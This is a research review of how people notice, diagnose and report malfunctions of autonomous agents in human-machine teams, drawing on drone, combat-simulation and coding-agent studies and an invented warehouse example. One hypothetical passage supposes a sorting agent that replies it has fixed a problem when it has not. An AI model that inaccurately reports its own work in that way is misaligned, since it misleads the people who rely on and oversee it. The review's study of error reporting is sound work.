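# How people report malfunctions of autonomous agents in human-machine teams

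## What counts as reporting a malfunction in a human-machine team?

In a human-autonomy team, at least one person and at least one autonomous agent have distinct roles and depend on each other to reach a shared goal. The agent may be software or a robot, and it decides and acts with some independence. It might fly a drone while two people navigate and take photographs, or choose a loading bay for every parcel in a warehouse while people fill the trucks. A malfunction is any failure of the agent, or of the sensors, screens and data feeds that support it, that disturbs the team's work. A malfunction report is a message telling someone that something is wrong.

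There is a good deal of research on human-machine teams, but little of it examines how people report malfunctions. *From testbeds to high-stakes work* (Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 104 empirical studies from 2015 to 2025. Researchers examined performance most often, followed by trust, explainability, decision-making and team processes. That list does not include whether people reported faults. Most of the evidence on reporting therefore comes from studies of related questions, and it is easy to misread without strictly defined terms.

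### Teammate or tool

*A pilot-wellness-informed ecological framework for human-autonomy teaming in future fighter aviation* contrasts ordinary automation, which does a narrow job that its designers specified in advance, with autonomous agents, which have more latitude and choose among courses of action under uncertainty. Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, illustrate the difference with a pilot who readily trusts an autopilot, setting heading and altitude much as one picks a floor in a lift. The same pilot would probably balk at flying a dangerous mission with an autonomous drone in place of a trusted wingman. The pilot's life depends on the decisions of both machines, but the pilot can easily verify what the autopilot does, whereas relying on the drone means giving up control and hoping that it will help when needed.

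Every such machine runs on algorithms, so Lyons and colleagues place the distinction between a tool and a teammate "in the eye of the human beholder". They describe a survey in which about a third of workers regarded the intelligent technology they worked with as a teammate. Their test for a human-autonomy team has five parts: the machine has a high degree of agency, it communicates, it conveys what it intends to do, it shares a working understanding of the task and the team with the people, and the people and the machine depend on each other. Many real systems would meet only some of these conditions. In one of their examples, a warehouse cart might choose its own goals and plan where to put stock but have no apparent social relationship with anyone.

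Researchers have not applied the label consistently either. Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, read 252 papers that used the phrase "human-AI team" and dropped 111 of them because the phrase meant only that a system contained people and AI. They sorted the teams in the 53 experimental papers they finally analysed into five types. In one paper, a person and an AI checked faces at the door of a restricted building; in another, two people and an AI carried out an aerial photography mission. Hughes and Habli doubt that findings transfer freely between such different teams, and that doubt applies equally to findings about who reports a fault to whom.

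Some critics would drop the word "teammate" altogether. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) summarises the position of the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, who wants designers to build powerful tools that keep people in control because talk of teammates blurs who is responsible. The debate continues in *Should we Make AI More Tool-like or Teammate-Like?* (2025), a set of essays on the question. *What's in a Name?* (2026) starts from the observation that adoption of the term has outpaced the evidence.

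The dispute over whether an agent is a tool or a teammate matters for malfunction reports because it affects who can receive them. A report about a tool has to go to a person, but a teammate that can take in a message and change course could also receive reports about itself. Accepting that possibility doesn't require settling the rest of the dispute. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) uses "teammate" for anything with its own role that works interdependently with others, and holds that the word implies neither human likeness nor any loss of human control. It compares AI teammates to working animals.

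### Where the malfunction starts

In an invented warehouse, a packer puts parcels on a belt, where a scanner reads their labels. A sorting agent uses the scans to send each parcel to a bay, and a loader moves parcels from the bays into trucks. A shift lead runs the floor and can stop the agent or call maintenance. Leeds parcels normally go to bay 4 and York parcels to bay 5. One morning bay 4 is full, so the loader types a message telling the agent to send Leeds parcels to bay 6.

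In the first version of the story, the agent misreads the instruction and applies it to York as well. In the second, it reads the instruction correctly, but a faulty scanner registers York labels as Leeds, and the agent acts correctly on the data it has. In both versions, the loader finds York parcels in bay 6.

The two cases differ in their error source, meaning where the malfunction originates. The misread instruction is an agent failure, which lies in the agent's own understanding, anticipation or decisions. The bad scanner is a system fault, which lies in the displays, sensors, data or hardware beneath the agent. Some studies call these "autonomy failure" and "automation failure", but the second label can mislead. *Communication Strategies in Human-Autonomy Teams During Technological Failures* (Harrison, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) analyses a drone experiment in which an automation failure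 was a screen that stopped showing someone the information they needed.

How far back to trace a fault is partly a choice. Skraaning and Jamieson proposed a broader taxonomy of automation failures, and several colleagues replied that the frame should be wider still. Cooke, in *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems*, places such failures in a system of many people and many machine parts. Chiou (2024), in *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, argues that the concept of automation failure itself runs into limits as the boundaries of the system expand. In the warehouse, the scanner may have failed because nobody had cleaned it for a month. A better agent might also have flagged an implausible surge of parcels for Leeds, in which case some of the fault is the agent's. The split between agent failure and system fault is still worth keeping,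 because it matches the loader's decision about whether there is any point in telling the agent.

### Reporting, correcting, working around, escalating

The loader who finds a York parcel in bay 6 can work around the malfunction by carrying the parcel to bay 5. The truck leaves with the right parcels, but the cause remains and nobody else knows about the problem. The loader can instead type "York goes to bay 5". This may correct the agent if it had misread the earlier instruction, but it doesn't tell anyone that something went wrong. In a log of the exchange, the message would look like another routine command.

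To count as a report, a message must convey that there is a problem. "York parcels are turning up in bay 6" is a report whether the loader types it to the agent, shouts it to the packer or tells the shift lead. A report need not give a cause, and any cause it gives can be wrong. A message can also both report a problem and correct the agent ("you've misread me, only Leeds goes to bay 6"), which creates difficulty for researchers who must assign each message to one category.

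Escalation means taking the problem to someone with more authority or more ability to fix it. When the loader tells the shift lead, that is both a report and an escalation. Telling the packer is only a report, unless the packer knows how to reset the scanner.

Good team performance after a malfunction is weak evidence that anyone reported it, because a team can recover quickly when one person fixes the problem without telling anyone. Recovery can also be slow after a prompt, accurate report if the recipient could do nothing about the malfunction.

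### From the first wrong parcel to a working line

This report groups the evidence into five steps. Someone notices the malfunction, locates its source, decides whether to report it, and chooses whom to tell, and then the team resolves the problem. The steps are a way to organize findings from separate lines of research, not an established model of how people behave. People skip steps and return to earlier ones.

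The first step is noticing the malfunction, which isn't simple in the warehouse. One York parcel in bay 6 could be a packer's mistake, but a third or fourth suggests a pattern. The packer, who sees only the belt, may notice nothing in either version of the story, while the loader sees where the parcels end up but not the scan.

To locate the source, the loader has to tell a misread instruction from a misread label, but the parcels in bay 6 look the same in both cases. The agent's record would help. If it lists these parcels as York, the agent read the labels correctly and probably misread the instruction. If it lists them as Leeds, the scanner probably misread the labels. A loader with a truck waiting may well not check the record. The loader can also report first and leave the diagnosis to somebody else, which is one reason not to treat the order of the steps as fixed.

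The loader who typed the original instruction must then decide whether to speak up. Organisational researchers call raising a problem with someone who could act on it "voice", and not raising it "silence". The loader may wonder whether the wording was at fault, and may prefer to shift parcels by hand rather than raise the problem. The loader has the same reason for reluctance in both versions, since they don't know which one is true. Psychological safety, the shared belief that a team will not punish someone for speaking up, is one factor that could affect the decision.

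A loader who decides to speak up must choose whom to tell. The loader can reach the agent, the packer, the shift lead and a maintenance contractor outside the team. The National Academies' committee says that communication in general has to reach the right team member at the right time, and that recognising either can take considerable experience. The team's structure also limits whom the loader can tell. Hughes and Habli use a classification from psychology that distinguishes teams where messages pass through one central member, teams where they travel up and down a hierarchy, and teams where anyone may address anyone. If the team lets the loader address the agent, it makes sense to tell the agent about the misread instruction. But when the scanner is faulty, the agent can truthfully answer that, according to its data, it has sent no York parcels to bay 6.

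Resolution ends the sequence. In the first version a clearer instruction may be enough, but in the second someone has to repair or replace the scanner, or take the agent off the job while people sort by eye. Resolution time is the interval from the start of a malfunction until the team is working normally again, though some studies measure it from when someone detects the malfunction. Suppose the first York parcel goes to the wrong place at 9:00, the loader notices at 9:20, and sorting is back to normal at 9:50. Resolution time is 50 minutes if measured from the start of the malfunction, but 30 if measured from detection, which leaves out the 20 minutes before the loader noticed.

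### What the experiments record

Real malfunctions happen without warning, and investigators often disagree about their causes. Much of the experimental work avoids both problems by using Wizard of Oz studies, in which a hidden person plays the agent. In the drone experiments described in *An Empirical Exploration of Resilience in Human-Autonomy Teams*, two participants believed that a synthetic agent was piloting the aircraft, but the pilot was a trained experimenter in another room who used a restricted vocabulary to pass for a computer.

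The method lets researchers script the same failure for every team at the same point in the task, so they know its source. It also lets them study a kind of agent that engineers have not yet built.

However, a team's behavior also depends partly on whether participants believe their teammate is a machine. Demir, McNeese and Cooke (2019), in *The Evolution of Human-Autonomy Teams in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems Operations*, describe an experiment in which an ordinary participant played the pilot in every team, but only some teams were told that the pilot was synthetic. Those teams made more suggestions and did less planning than the others. The script is a more serious limit for studying reporting. It fixes in advance how the agent will respond to a message about its own mistake, so the experiment cannot test whether telling the agent works. An imitation of a machine with a small vocabulary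 is also a doubtful guide to how people would address an agent that converses fluently.

These experiments mostly measure communication by counting messages, and they usually distinguish pushing information from pulling it. Pushing is sending information unasked, as when the packer tells the loader that a large York order is on its way. Pulling is asking for it, as when the loader asks the packer where the York order is. Harrison and colleagues counted three kinds of message as pushing (status updates, suggestions and planning ahead) and two as pulling (questions about others' status and repeated requests). They then divided the counts by the minutes a team had spent on each situation.

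None of the five categories is "reports a malfunction". A loader's announcement that York parcels are in bay 6 would probably count as a status update, like any routine announcement. "Why is York in bay 6?" would count as pulling, although everyone who heard it would learn that something was wrong. A rise in messages during a failure also doesn't show that people are reporting it. When a participant's screen went blank in the drone task, the workaround was to get the missing figures from a teammate, which generated messages even if nobody mentioned the screen. Harrison and colleagues acknowledge that their failures called for communication, which was also what they measured.

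Some measures are even cruder. To study the rhythm of a team's conversation, Demir, McNeese and Cooke recorded only whether each member sent a message in each minute. This record can show that a team is falling into rigid patterns, but not whether the photographer raised the alarm or asked for the altitude in a given minute. To measure reporting directly, researchers would need to know what a message said, who received it, and how much time passed between the start of the malfunction and its first mention.

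## How do people notice a malfunction and judge where it came from?

The sign of a malfunction that people notice is often several steps away from its cause. *Understanding and Resolving Failures in Human-Robot Interaction* (Honig and Oron-Gilad, 2018), a review of 52 studies of how people deal with robots that go wrong, calls these steps faults, errors and failures. A fault, such as poor lighting, puts the robot into an error state, such as an inability to recognize a face. The error then produces a failure, which is behavior that departs from what the robot ought to be doing. People usually see only the failure. In the warehouse, the loader sees a York parcel in the wrong bay, but the fault may be dirt on the scanner.

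### What makes a malfunction visible

Some malfunctions are obvious, such as a robot's wheel falling off. Others, such as data that never reaches the module that needs it, have no obvious symptom. People sometimes fail to notice a malfunction even when the robot's behavior plainly changes. Honig and Oron-Gilad attribute this to inexperience with the robot, a lack of supervision, or poor situation awareness, meaning a weak grasp of what the robot is doing and what is happening around it.

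Honig and Oron-Gilad base their account of what has to happen next on research into how people process warnings. A person must notice the symptom and attend to it long enough to make sense of it. They then fit it to what they already believe about the robot, and must care enough to act before they choose a response and carry it out. A block at any stage can prevent the later ones. The model includes reporting, since a user who cannot fix the robot still needs enough motivation to tell a technician or a carer. But Honig and Oron-Gilad found no research on persuasion by robots that examined people's motivation to get failures solved.

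Designers can make symptoms easier to notice. In one experiment that the review describes, a robot in difficulty used sound and light to ask bystanders for help. People took the sound to mean that it needed help and the light to show how urgently. In another, inexperienced users who looked after robots while doing a second task identified solutions and divided their time better with a smartphone app than with lights and buttons on the robot. These aids depend on the machine detecting its own trouble. If the sorting agent has misread an instruction, it detects no error and so displays none.

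The review summarises what researchers knew in 2018. Almost all the failures in the studies were technical, and none of the studies focused on human error. The review also covers teams poorly, because about 86 per cent of the experiments involved one person alone with a robot, so usually no teammate could have noticed the failure first.

People can also see a malfunction where there is none. Honig and Oron-Gilad therefore count unexpected behavior as failure even when the designers intended it. In one of their examples, experimenters scripted a humanoid robot to cheat at rock-paper-scissors in two ways. When the robot announced a different hand from the one it had played, people tended to think it was malfunctioning. When it changed its hand gesture after the fact, they thought it was cheating on purpose.

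Malfunctions can be harder to notice in AI agents that write text or code, because their bad work can look just like their good work. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks to complete with a coding agent. The agent's code was either correct, defective in a way that made the automatic checks fail, or defective in a way that the checks did not catch. Participants readily identified the faulty code when a check failed. They often missed the defects that the checks did not catch, and were often highly confident when they missed them.

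Participants missed the defects in different ways, which matters for reporting. Some ran generic checks that could not have exposed the defect, and some never produced any evidence relevant to it. Others saw the evidence but misread it. A more prominent warning might help the first two groups, but the third failed at comprehension rather than attention. In the researchers' earlier interviews with 12 regular users of AI, one recalled that an invented citation had "snapped me out of it". A visible failure can evidently prompt people to look harder, though the interviews don't establish how long that lasts.

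In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) asked 73 experienced users of AI agents about a range of failures, and the users considered the more severe failures harder to notice. People who had experienced a given failure thought it easier to notice than people who had not. Experience may well teach people what to look for, but anyone who had a failure without noticing it would have said it had never happened to them, which could explain some of the difference. The study collected opinions about noticeability and did not test whether people noticed the failures.

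The pattern of errors probably matters as well as their severity. If every York parcel went to bay 6, the loader would soon spot a rule, but might never see one if the same number of mistakes were scattered across cities and days. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) examines this question and notes that little earlier research had compared different patterns of AI error. It links a human-AI team's performance to the AI's accuracy and to people's ability to detect errors and understand how the system behaves.

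Psychologists call such a picture a mental model. Honig and Oron-Gilad draw on research in which computer users built models that fitted their own experience, even where they had no evidence for their assumptions. Their beliefs about different parts of a system were not necessarily consistent with each other. A loader might believe that the agent "gets confused when it's busy" and that the scanner never fails, and so blame the agent for every misrouted parcel. Screens could correct these models but often don't. *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024) describes aviation cases in which cockpit displays did not give crews the information they needed about what the automatic flight system was doing.

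### From symptom to source

People can notice that something is wrong and still have little idea where it started. According to Honig and Oron-Gilad, even trained roboticists often cannot see how a robot's symptoms relate to the cause. One reason, according to Cooke, is that a single failure can cascade through a system and affect other components. For example, she traces the Boeing 737 MAX accident to a failed sensor and to Boeing's failure to draw attention to the new automation and how it would behave. As in the warehouse scanner case, the automation worked as designed, but on bad data.

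The evidence needed to identify a malfunction's source is often in a different place from the symptom, and one team member may see the symptom while another has that evidence. In the experiments described in *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026), AI agents often diagnosed problems through code and logs, while people checked whether the results made physical sense.

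A malfunction can be hard to diagnose even with a full log. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) tested automated diagnosis on logs from 127 systems in which several AI agents pass work to one another. Experts had marked what went wrong in these logs. The best method identified the responsible agent in 53.5 per cent of cases but the decisive step in only 14.2 per cent, according to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026). The original paper also reports that the methods were better at working out which agent failed most often over many runs than at explaining any single run. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that when agents depend on one another, more than one step can reasonably count as the cause, so there may not always be one right answer. The percentages above describe software from 2025 and give no error rate for people.

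The closest experiment with people used a naval war game. Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, recruited 30 video-game players and analysed the play of 26, each over six games. Every minute, the player decided how many of five aircraft to send to defend their own carrier and how many to send to attack the enemy's. One AI adviser recommended a number for defence and another recommended a number for attack. The player had 30 seconds to type a decision, and a game ran for up to seven minutes before the final score appeared. The screen also showed a running score, so the feedback was less delayed than the paper's title suggests. But players were not told which of a dozen or so earlier choices had hurt their score.

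Neither adviser was fully reliable. Across the games, players scored best when they sent defenders late and a few at a time, but the defence adviser favoured sending them at once and in a batch. The timing of the attack mattered less, so after a bad game players should have looked first at their defence. Many instead left their defence as it was and launched their attack later. Players who had attacked early changed their timing after a bad game significantly more often than those who had attacked late, and after a good game they tended to repeat what they had done. Parakh and Feigh conclude that people misattributed the failure and corrected the wrong thing.

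Parakh and Feigh do not report how often participants blamed the wrong action or the wrong agent. They inferred blame from changes in strategy. After every game they asked players whether each adviser had made a completely incorrect suggestion, but they did not analyse the answers. Their own explanation for the late attacks also weakens this inference. They suggest that players felt they had lost because they had too little defence, and so held aircraft back. If that is right, these players were roughly correct about the problem but chose a poor remedy, which is a different mistake from blaming the attack adviser.

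Parakh and Feigh also judged players against a questionable benchmark, a sequence of suggestions that the advisers had produced with no human involved. A player who departed from it early would have faced a different battle from then on. The "best" strategy was only the one that had scored best in these games. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people facing late, combined feedback often adjust something that matters little. It is much weaker evidence about whom they hold responsible, and it provides no evidence about what they would report, since the players had nobody to report to.

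People can also mistake an agent's malfunction for their own error. Cooke writes that in the drone experiment with scripted failures, some participants indicated that the mistakes must be their own, because they were new to the task and the artificial intelligence ought to know better. Someone who sincerely believes this sees no malfunction to report, so questions of blame or the courage to speak up do not arise.

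### Trust after a breakdown

Trust ratings also show, indirectly, where people think a problem lies. *Team and Individual Trust Progression for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2022) describes a simulated combat mission in Minecraft with 22 teams of three. Two members of each team each controlled a robotic vehicle, and the third coordinated. Hidden experimenters performed the vehicles' autonomous functions, such as alerting an operator to possible infantry. The analysis covered the 44 vehicle operators. After each of six phases, they rated on a seven-point scale how far they could rely on their vehicle, the other operator, the coordinator and the whole team.

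In the third phase one vehicle stopped moving, and the other had to drive to it so that it could be mended. The average ratings before, during and after were these:

| Who rated what | Phase 2 | Phase 3 (breakdown) | Phase 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue 1, own vehicle | 6.14 | 4.95 | 6.18 |
| Blue 2, own vehicle | 6.45 | 5.64 | 6.41 |
| Blue 1, team | 6.55 | 6.50 | 6.45 |
| Blue 2, team | 6.36 | 6.18 | 6.50 |

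Trust in the vehicle fell significantly but had recovered by the fifth phase. Trust in the team did not change significantly over the mission. In the last phase, one vehicle lost most of its vision and the other had to lead it out. Trust in the vehicles dipped again, but not significantly.

In 18 of the 22 teams, Blue 2's vehicle was the one that broke down. But when the researchers analysed the two roles separately, it was Blue 1 whose trust fell significantly, even though Blue 1's own vehicle was usually still working. They suggest that Blue 1's vehicle had to go out of its way to help the broken one, which may have lowered Blue 1's opinion of the vehicles in general.

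The contrast between the operators is weaker than it sounds. Blue 2's average trust also fell, by about 0.8 of a point compared with 1.2 for Blue 1. The study found no three-way interaction, which would have indicated that the pattern of trust across the phases differed between the two roles. A significant result for one group and a non-significant one for the other does not establish that the groups differ.

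This study measured trust rather than reporting. An operator might trust a vehicle less without telling anyone, or report a breakdown immediately and trust the vehicle as much as before. The rating also covered both the vehicle's autonomy and its wheels, so a low score does not show whether the operator suspected an agent failure or a system fault. The ratings do support the idea that people can lose confidence in one machine without losing it in the team around it, and a measure of team trust alone would not have detected the breakdown.

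### When the cause can wait

In airline operations, there is a good argument that the cause of an automation failure is often irrelevant to the person dealing with it. Things go wrong constantly, and handling them is a normal part of the job. When automation misbehaves, the pilot gets the aircraft back to a stable state, often by switching the automation off and flying by hand, without first working out whether the fault is in the control software or in the actuator it commands. Once there is time to think, pilots commonly leave the automation off until maintenance staff can investigate safely on the ground.

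The argument holds for the order of work, because people should deal with parcels piling up or an aircraft losing height before spending five minutes on a diagnosis. It also holds where every problem goes to one recipient. If warehouse rules require the loader to call the shift lead about anything odd, a guess at the cause might only mislead the shift lead.

It depends, though, on conditions that pilots have and many other people don't. A pilot can switch the automation off and do its job alone, but the loader can't stop the sorting agent and has to tell someone who can, just to stabilise the line. Stabilising may also take a little diagnosis, since a person has to know which of several automatic systems to switch off. Aviation also has maintenance staff whose job is to find the cause later. Where nobody has that job, a cause that the operator ignores may stay unknown, especially if the workaround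 hides the symptom.

Knowing the cause of a malfunction helps a person decide whom to tell if different recipients can fix different problems and it takes a long time to find out that a report to the wrong one has failed. In a made-up example, the loader thinks it equally likely that the agent misread the instruction and that the scanner is faulty. Telling the agent takes 2 minutes and works only if the agent misread the instruction. Going to the shift lead takes 15 minutes and works either way. If the loader can tell after those 2 minutes whether the message worked, trying the agent first and then the shift lead if necessary takes 9.5 minutes on average. Spending a minute checking the agent's record to find the true source, then going to the right recipient, also takes 9.5 minutes on average, so the diagnosis saves no time.

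Now suppose the agent replies that it has corrected the problem, and the loader needs 10 minutes to discover that it hasn't. Trying the agent first now takes 13.5 minutes on average, while checking the record first still takes 9.5. The one-minute check is now worth making because it saves 4 minutes on average, even though the chance of a scanner fault hasn't changed.

The cause also affects who else needs a warning. If the agent misread one instruction about one bay, the problem probably ends there. But a faulty scanner may be feeding wrong labels to the stock count and the customer's tracking page, and the people who rely on those can't see the parcel to notice the error. The loader can recognise this risk without knowing what is wrong with the scanner. They only need to notice that the agent recorded "Leeds" for a parcel labelled "York", and report both facts.

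## Does it matter whether the agent or an underlying system failed?

In principle, it should matter whether the agent or an underlying system failed, because this affects whether telling the agent would help. But no published experiment appears to have varied the source of the error and then recorded whether people reported the malfunction, whom they told and how long the team took to recover. There is therefore no direct evidence that people report agent failures and system faults differently.

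The closest available evidence comes from a drone experiment, analysed by Harrison and colleagues, in which the same teams faced both agent failures and system faults. The teams exchanged more messages during agent failures, but it is much less clear that the source of the error caused the difference, or that any of the extra messages were reports.

### Reasons to expect a difference

The source of a failure might matter because different people can fix different things, and also because misjudging it could cause harm. In a NASA poster about operators who oversee several vehicles at once, Biltekoff and Chancey consider operators who misjudge how far an automation error extends. An operator who blames something shared by whole groups of vehicles, when only one vehicle is at fault, may cause healthy vehicles to be taken out of service for inspection. If the problem is wider but the operator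 blames a single component, unsafe vehicles may be left running. Either operator could report promptly to the right person and still do harm, because the report named the wrong source.

People's reactions to a failure can also depend on what they think caused it. *Design Principles for Human-Agent Interaction* (2026) cites Liu and Cao's finding that an AI agent's apology can outperform a person's when people attribute the failure to a technical or external cause. The advantage reverses when the failure is framed as an internal or human error. Responding to an apology differs greatly from reporting a fault, but the finding concerns the cause people believed in, which would also guide their reports. If an experimenter scripts a scanner fault, a loader who thinks an instruction was misread will still write to the agent. A study of error source and reporting would therefore have to record both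 what failed and what participants thought had failed.

In the experiments described in *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation*, the person working with the AI agents made only one fix, to the process that connected the agents to the equipment. This fits the idea that people end up handling system faults, but a single fix doesn't establish a pattern.

Some researchers have measured something close to reporting without comparing error sources. In *Team Situation Awareness in Next Generation Combat Vehicle*, Kim (2021) studied 22 teams in a simulated combat mission like the one in the Minecraft trust study, with the same three roles. The staged disruptions also included a vehicle that lost its vision. The coordinator could escalate problems to maintenance support outside the team.

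For each disruption, a scorer listened to the team's conversation and recorded who perceived the problem first, who discussed it, who took part in the response, and whether the team overcame it. Kim then compared this record with an ideal version, which contained only the communication needed to solve the problem. Communication that matched the ideal counted as a hit, and unnecessary communication counted as a false alarm. Teams given detailed instructions scored better at requesting artillery than teams given rough ones, but not at dealing with disruptions.

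This score sheet comes closer to capturing a malfunction report than a message count does, because it records who took part in the conversation about the problem. But it doesn't record time. It also relies on what people say aloud, so it would not include a person who noticed the blind vehicle early and kept quiet.

A related study, *An Empirical Exploration of Resilience in Human-Autonomy Teams*, treats resilience as something that develops while a team maintains its performance, and examines how the team interacts during novel events. Resilience in this sense is a property of the whole team and does not show who reported what.

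### Six staged malfunctions

Harrison and colleagues studied 22 teams, each with two participants and a hidden experimenter as the pilot. The participants, aged 18 to 36, sat in the same room, separated by a partition, and communicated by text chat.

The navigator planned the route and sent the pilot the speed, altitude and radius for each waypoint. The pilot flew the aircraft and agreed on the speed and altitude with the photographer, who took the picture and told the others whether it was good. Each of the three could see only some of the information, so they had to exchange messages regularly even when nothing went wrong.

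After an hour of training, every team flew ten 40-minute missions over two seven-hour sessions, one or two weeks apart. Each mission had 11 to 20 targets. From the second mission on, the researchers assigned one agent failure and one system fault to chosen targets, and the team had a limited time to overcome each. Both kinds of problem had three versions, numbered from least to most complex.

| Malfunction | What went wrong | What overcame it |
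|---|---|---|
| Agent failure 1 | The pilot kept asking a question that a teammate had already answered | The teammate sent information about the next target |
| Agent failure 2 | The pilot flew on before the photographer had time to take the picture | The navigator or photographer noticed and sent the pilot back |
| Agent failure 3 | The pilot misunderstood its teammates and, for example, kept adjusting the altitude for the wrong target | The navigator sent information about the next target, or the photographer repeated the altitude for the current one |
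| System fault 1 | The photographer's screen lost the aircraft's status, including waypoint, time and distance | The photographer got the figures from the pilot |
| System fault 2 | The pilot's screen lost the current altitude and airspeed | The pilot got them from the photographer |
| System fault 3 | The pilot's screen also lost the remaining time, distance and bearing to the target | The pilot got the figures from the photographer and the navigator |

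The table sorts the malfunctions by their true source, which the participants could not always see. A photographer whose own screen went blank knew at once that a display had failed. When the pilot's screen supposedly failed, the participants saw no blank screen and would have learned of the failure when the pilot asked them for figures that it normally had. Agent failure 1 also reached them as an odd question from the pilot, one they had already answered, so they could easily have mistaken one failure for the other. Harrison and colleagues did not analyse what participants believed had gone wrong, so the experiment compares true sources rather than perceived ones.

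Every solution in the table also involved the agent. Even when the photographer's screen failed, the solution was to ask the pilot. None of the six malfunctions required a supervisor or a technician, and none resembled the dirty scanner in the warehouse, where telling the agent is useless. The researchers had decided in advance which recipient would be useful, and the team had no one else to tell, so the experiment cannot show whether people choose different recipients for different error sources.

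"Overcoming" a malfunction also had two meanings. A team overcame an agent failure by correcting it, which meant getting the pilot to behave properly again. Nobody on the team could repair a screen, so they worked around system faults by sending the missing figures over chat and still taking a good photograph. Neither outcome closely matches resolution, and neither required anyone to announce that something was wrong.

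### More messages during agent failures

Harrison and colleagues grouped the teams by performance: eight high, seven medium and seven low. They compared how many messages per minute each group pushed (sent unasked) and pulled (asked for) in three situations.

| Teams | Pushing: no failure | Pushing: system fault | Pushing: agent failure | Pulling: no failure | Pulling: system fault | Pulling: agent failure |
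|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.94 | 1.42 | 1.50 | 0.85 | 1.35 | 1.39 |
| Medium | 1.12 | 1.43 | 1.57 | 0.68 | 1.04 | 1.26 |
| High | 1.18 | 1.59 | 2.04 | 0.81 | 1.22 | 1.63 |
| All teams | 1.09 | 1.48 | 1.73 | 0.78 | 1.21 | 1.43 |

All three groups pushed more information during malfunctions than during normal flight. Medium and high performers also pushed significantly more during agent failures than during system faults. Low performers did not. Harrison and colleagues conclude that these teams failed to adjust to the more complex malfunctions.

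That conclusion is based on small differences. Low performers pushed 0.08 more messages per minute during agent failures than during system faults, and medium performers pushed 0.14 more. Teams had 11 to 20 targets in 40 minutes, or roughly two to four minutes for each, so the medium performers' increase was one extra message for every two to four agent failures. High performers pushed 0.45 more per minute, or about one or two extra messages for each agent failure.

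The order of the groups also changes when normal flight is the baseline. During agent failures, low performers pushed 0.56 more messages per minute than in normal flight, medium performers 0.45 more, and high performers 0.86 more. High performers still stand out, but low performers adjusted more than medium performers, so it's hard to see a steady progression from teams that adapt badly to teams that adapt well.

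The researchers had expected better teams to ask fewer questions as malfunctions became more complex, because asking takes a question and an answer, while a teammate who anticipates the need can send the information in one message. Instead, requests for information (pulling) rose along with unprompted sharing (pushing). Low performers asked significantly more than medium performers during system faults, and high performers asked more than medium performers during agent failures. A high rate of questions evidently doesn't show whether a team is good or bad.

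Pushing also increased over the nine missions that contained malfunctions, but dipped at the start of the second session, after a break of at least a week. Pulling trended slightly downward overall, but not within either session. The rise in pushing could reflect practice or just harder malfunctions, because each mission contained only one version of the agent failure and teams pushed more with each step up in complexity.

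In *The Dynamics of Trust and Verbal Anthropomorphism in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2021), Cohen, Demir and colleagues report that teams got better at overcoming system faults across the missions but worse at overcoming agent failures, even though they volunteered more information over time. The schedule of malfunctions may also account for some of this, but the result is a reason not to treat an increase in volunteered information as a sign that a problem is being solved.

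Teams changed the number of their messages, and Lematta (2019), in *Exploratory Team Cognition and Resilience in Human Agent Teaming*, also found more new message content or new pairings of sender and recipient in missions that introduced a novel malfunction.

### What else could explain the difference

Some of the difference between agent failures and system faults may come from differences in the pilot's script, so it is doubtful that these results show people speaking up more when the agent itself is at fault. The researchers coded the pilot's messages along with the participants', and "repeated request" is one of their two categories of pulling. In agent failure 1, the pilot is scripted to repeat a request, so the experimenter could raise the team's pulling rate before either participant typed anything. The pilot's questions about its missing altitude and airspeed would also have counted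 as pulling.

The scripted solutions have a similar effect on pushing. Each agent failure ended when somebody sent the pilot the right information or direction, and in the most complex failure the participants probably had to keep sending it. Harrison and colleagues offer this explanation. They also point out that a team could in theory overcome any of the malfunctions by pushing or pulling, but both are ways of exchanging task information.

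An unreported failure can produce more pushed messages than a reported one. In an invented example, a photographer types the correct altitude three times during an agent failure before the pilot responds. These are three pushed messages but no report, since nobody has said that the pilot misunderstood. During a system fault, the same photographer types "my status screen has gone blank" once and gets the figures. This single pushed message is also a report.

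Complexity is another possible explanation. Harrison and colleagues report that the agent failures were harder to deal with, and the experiment did not pair each one with a system fault of equal difficulty, so the source and the difficulty of a malfunction changed together. However, Cohen and colleagues report that teams overcame roughly equal proportions of both kinds of malfunction across the whole experiment. The agent failures may have taken more effort for the same rate of success.

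Pushing rose from agent failure 1 to agent failure 3 although the error source stayed the same, so something besides the source must affect it. But pushing stayed fairly level across the three system faults, even as more of the display went blank, so complexity alone doesn't explain the differences either. The simplest explanation may be that teams pushed more when the pilot had to be told something more than once, and that only an agent with faulty understanding needs this repetition.

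The order of the failures could also have mattered. In the schedule that Cohen and colleagues published, the system fault comes before the agent failure in six of the nine missions, always two targets apart. A team that had just dealt with a blank screen may have been more alert, or more tired, when the pilot began to fail. The effect was probably small, but a balanced order would have removed it.

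Measuring messages per minute creates a less obvious problem. Adjusting for time is reasonable because a longer malfunction leaves more time to type, but it also means that a quick solution raises the rate. If two teams each send four messages, and one gets its photograph after two minutes while the other needs four, their rates are 2.0 and 1.0, so the faster team looks like the better communicator.

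A control analysis gives some support to this concern. Harrison and colleagues found that the three performance groups did not differ in their total number of chat messages. They interpret this as evidence that their results are specific to pushing and pulling rather than general chattiness. If the control used plain counts, as its description suggests, the groups could also have matched because good teams sent about as many messages as the others in less time. The minutes spent on each malfunction would help distinguish these explanations. They would also be this experiment's closest measure of resolution time for each error source, but the paper only divides by them and does not report them.

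The link between pushing and performance is also partly circular. The researchers grouped the teams by a general mission score, how efficiently they handled each target, and how many malfunctions they overcame. Overcoming a malfunction required exchanging the right information, so teams that exchanged it had a better chance of joining the top group. The researchers then found that the top group exchanged more. The number of groups was also a judgment call. The researchers chose three, although the plot they used to decide bent at two and at four.

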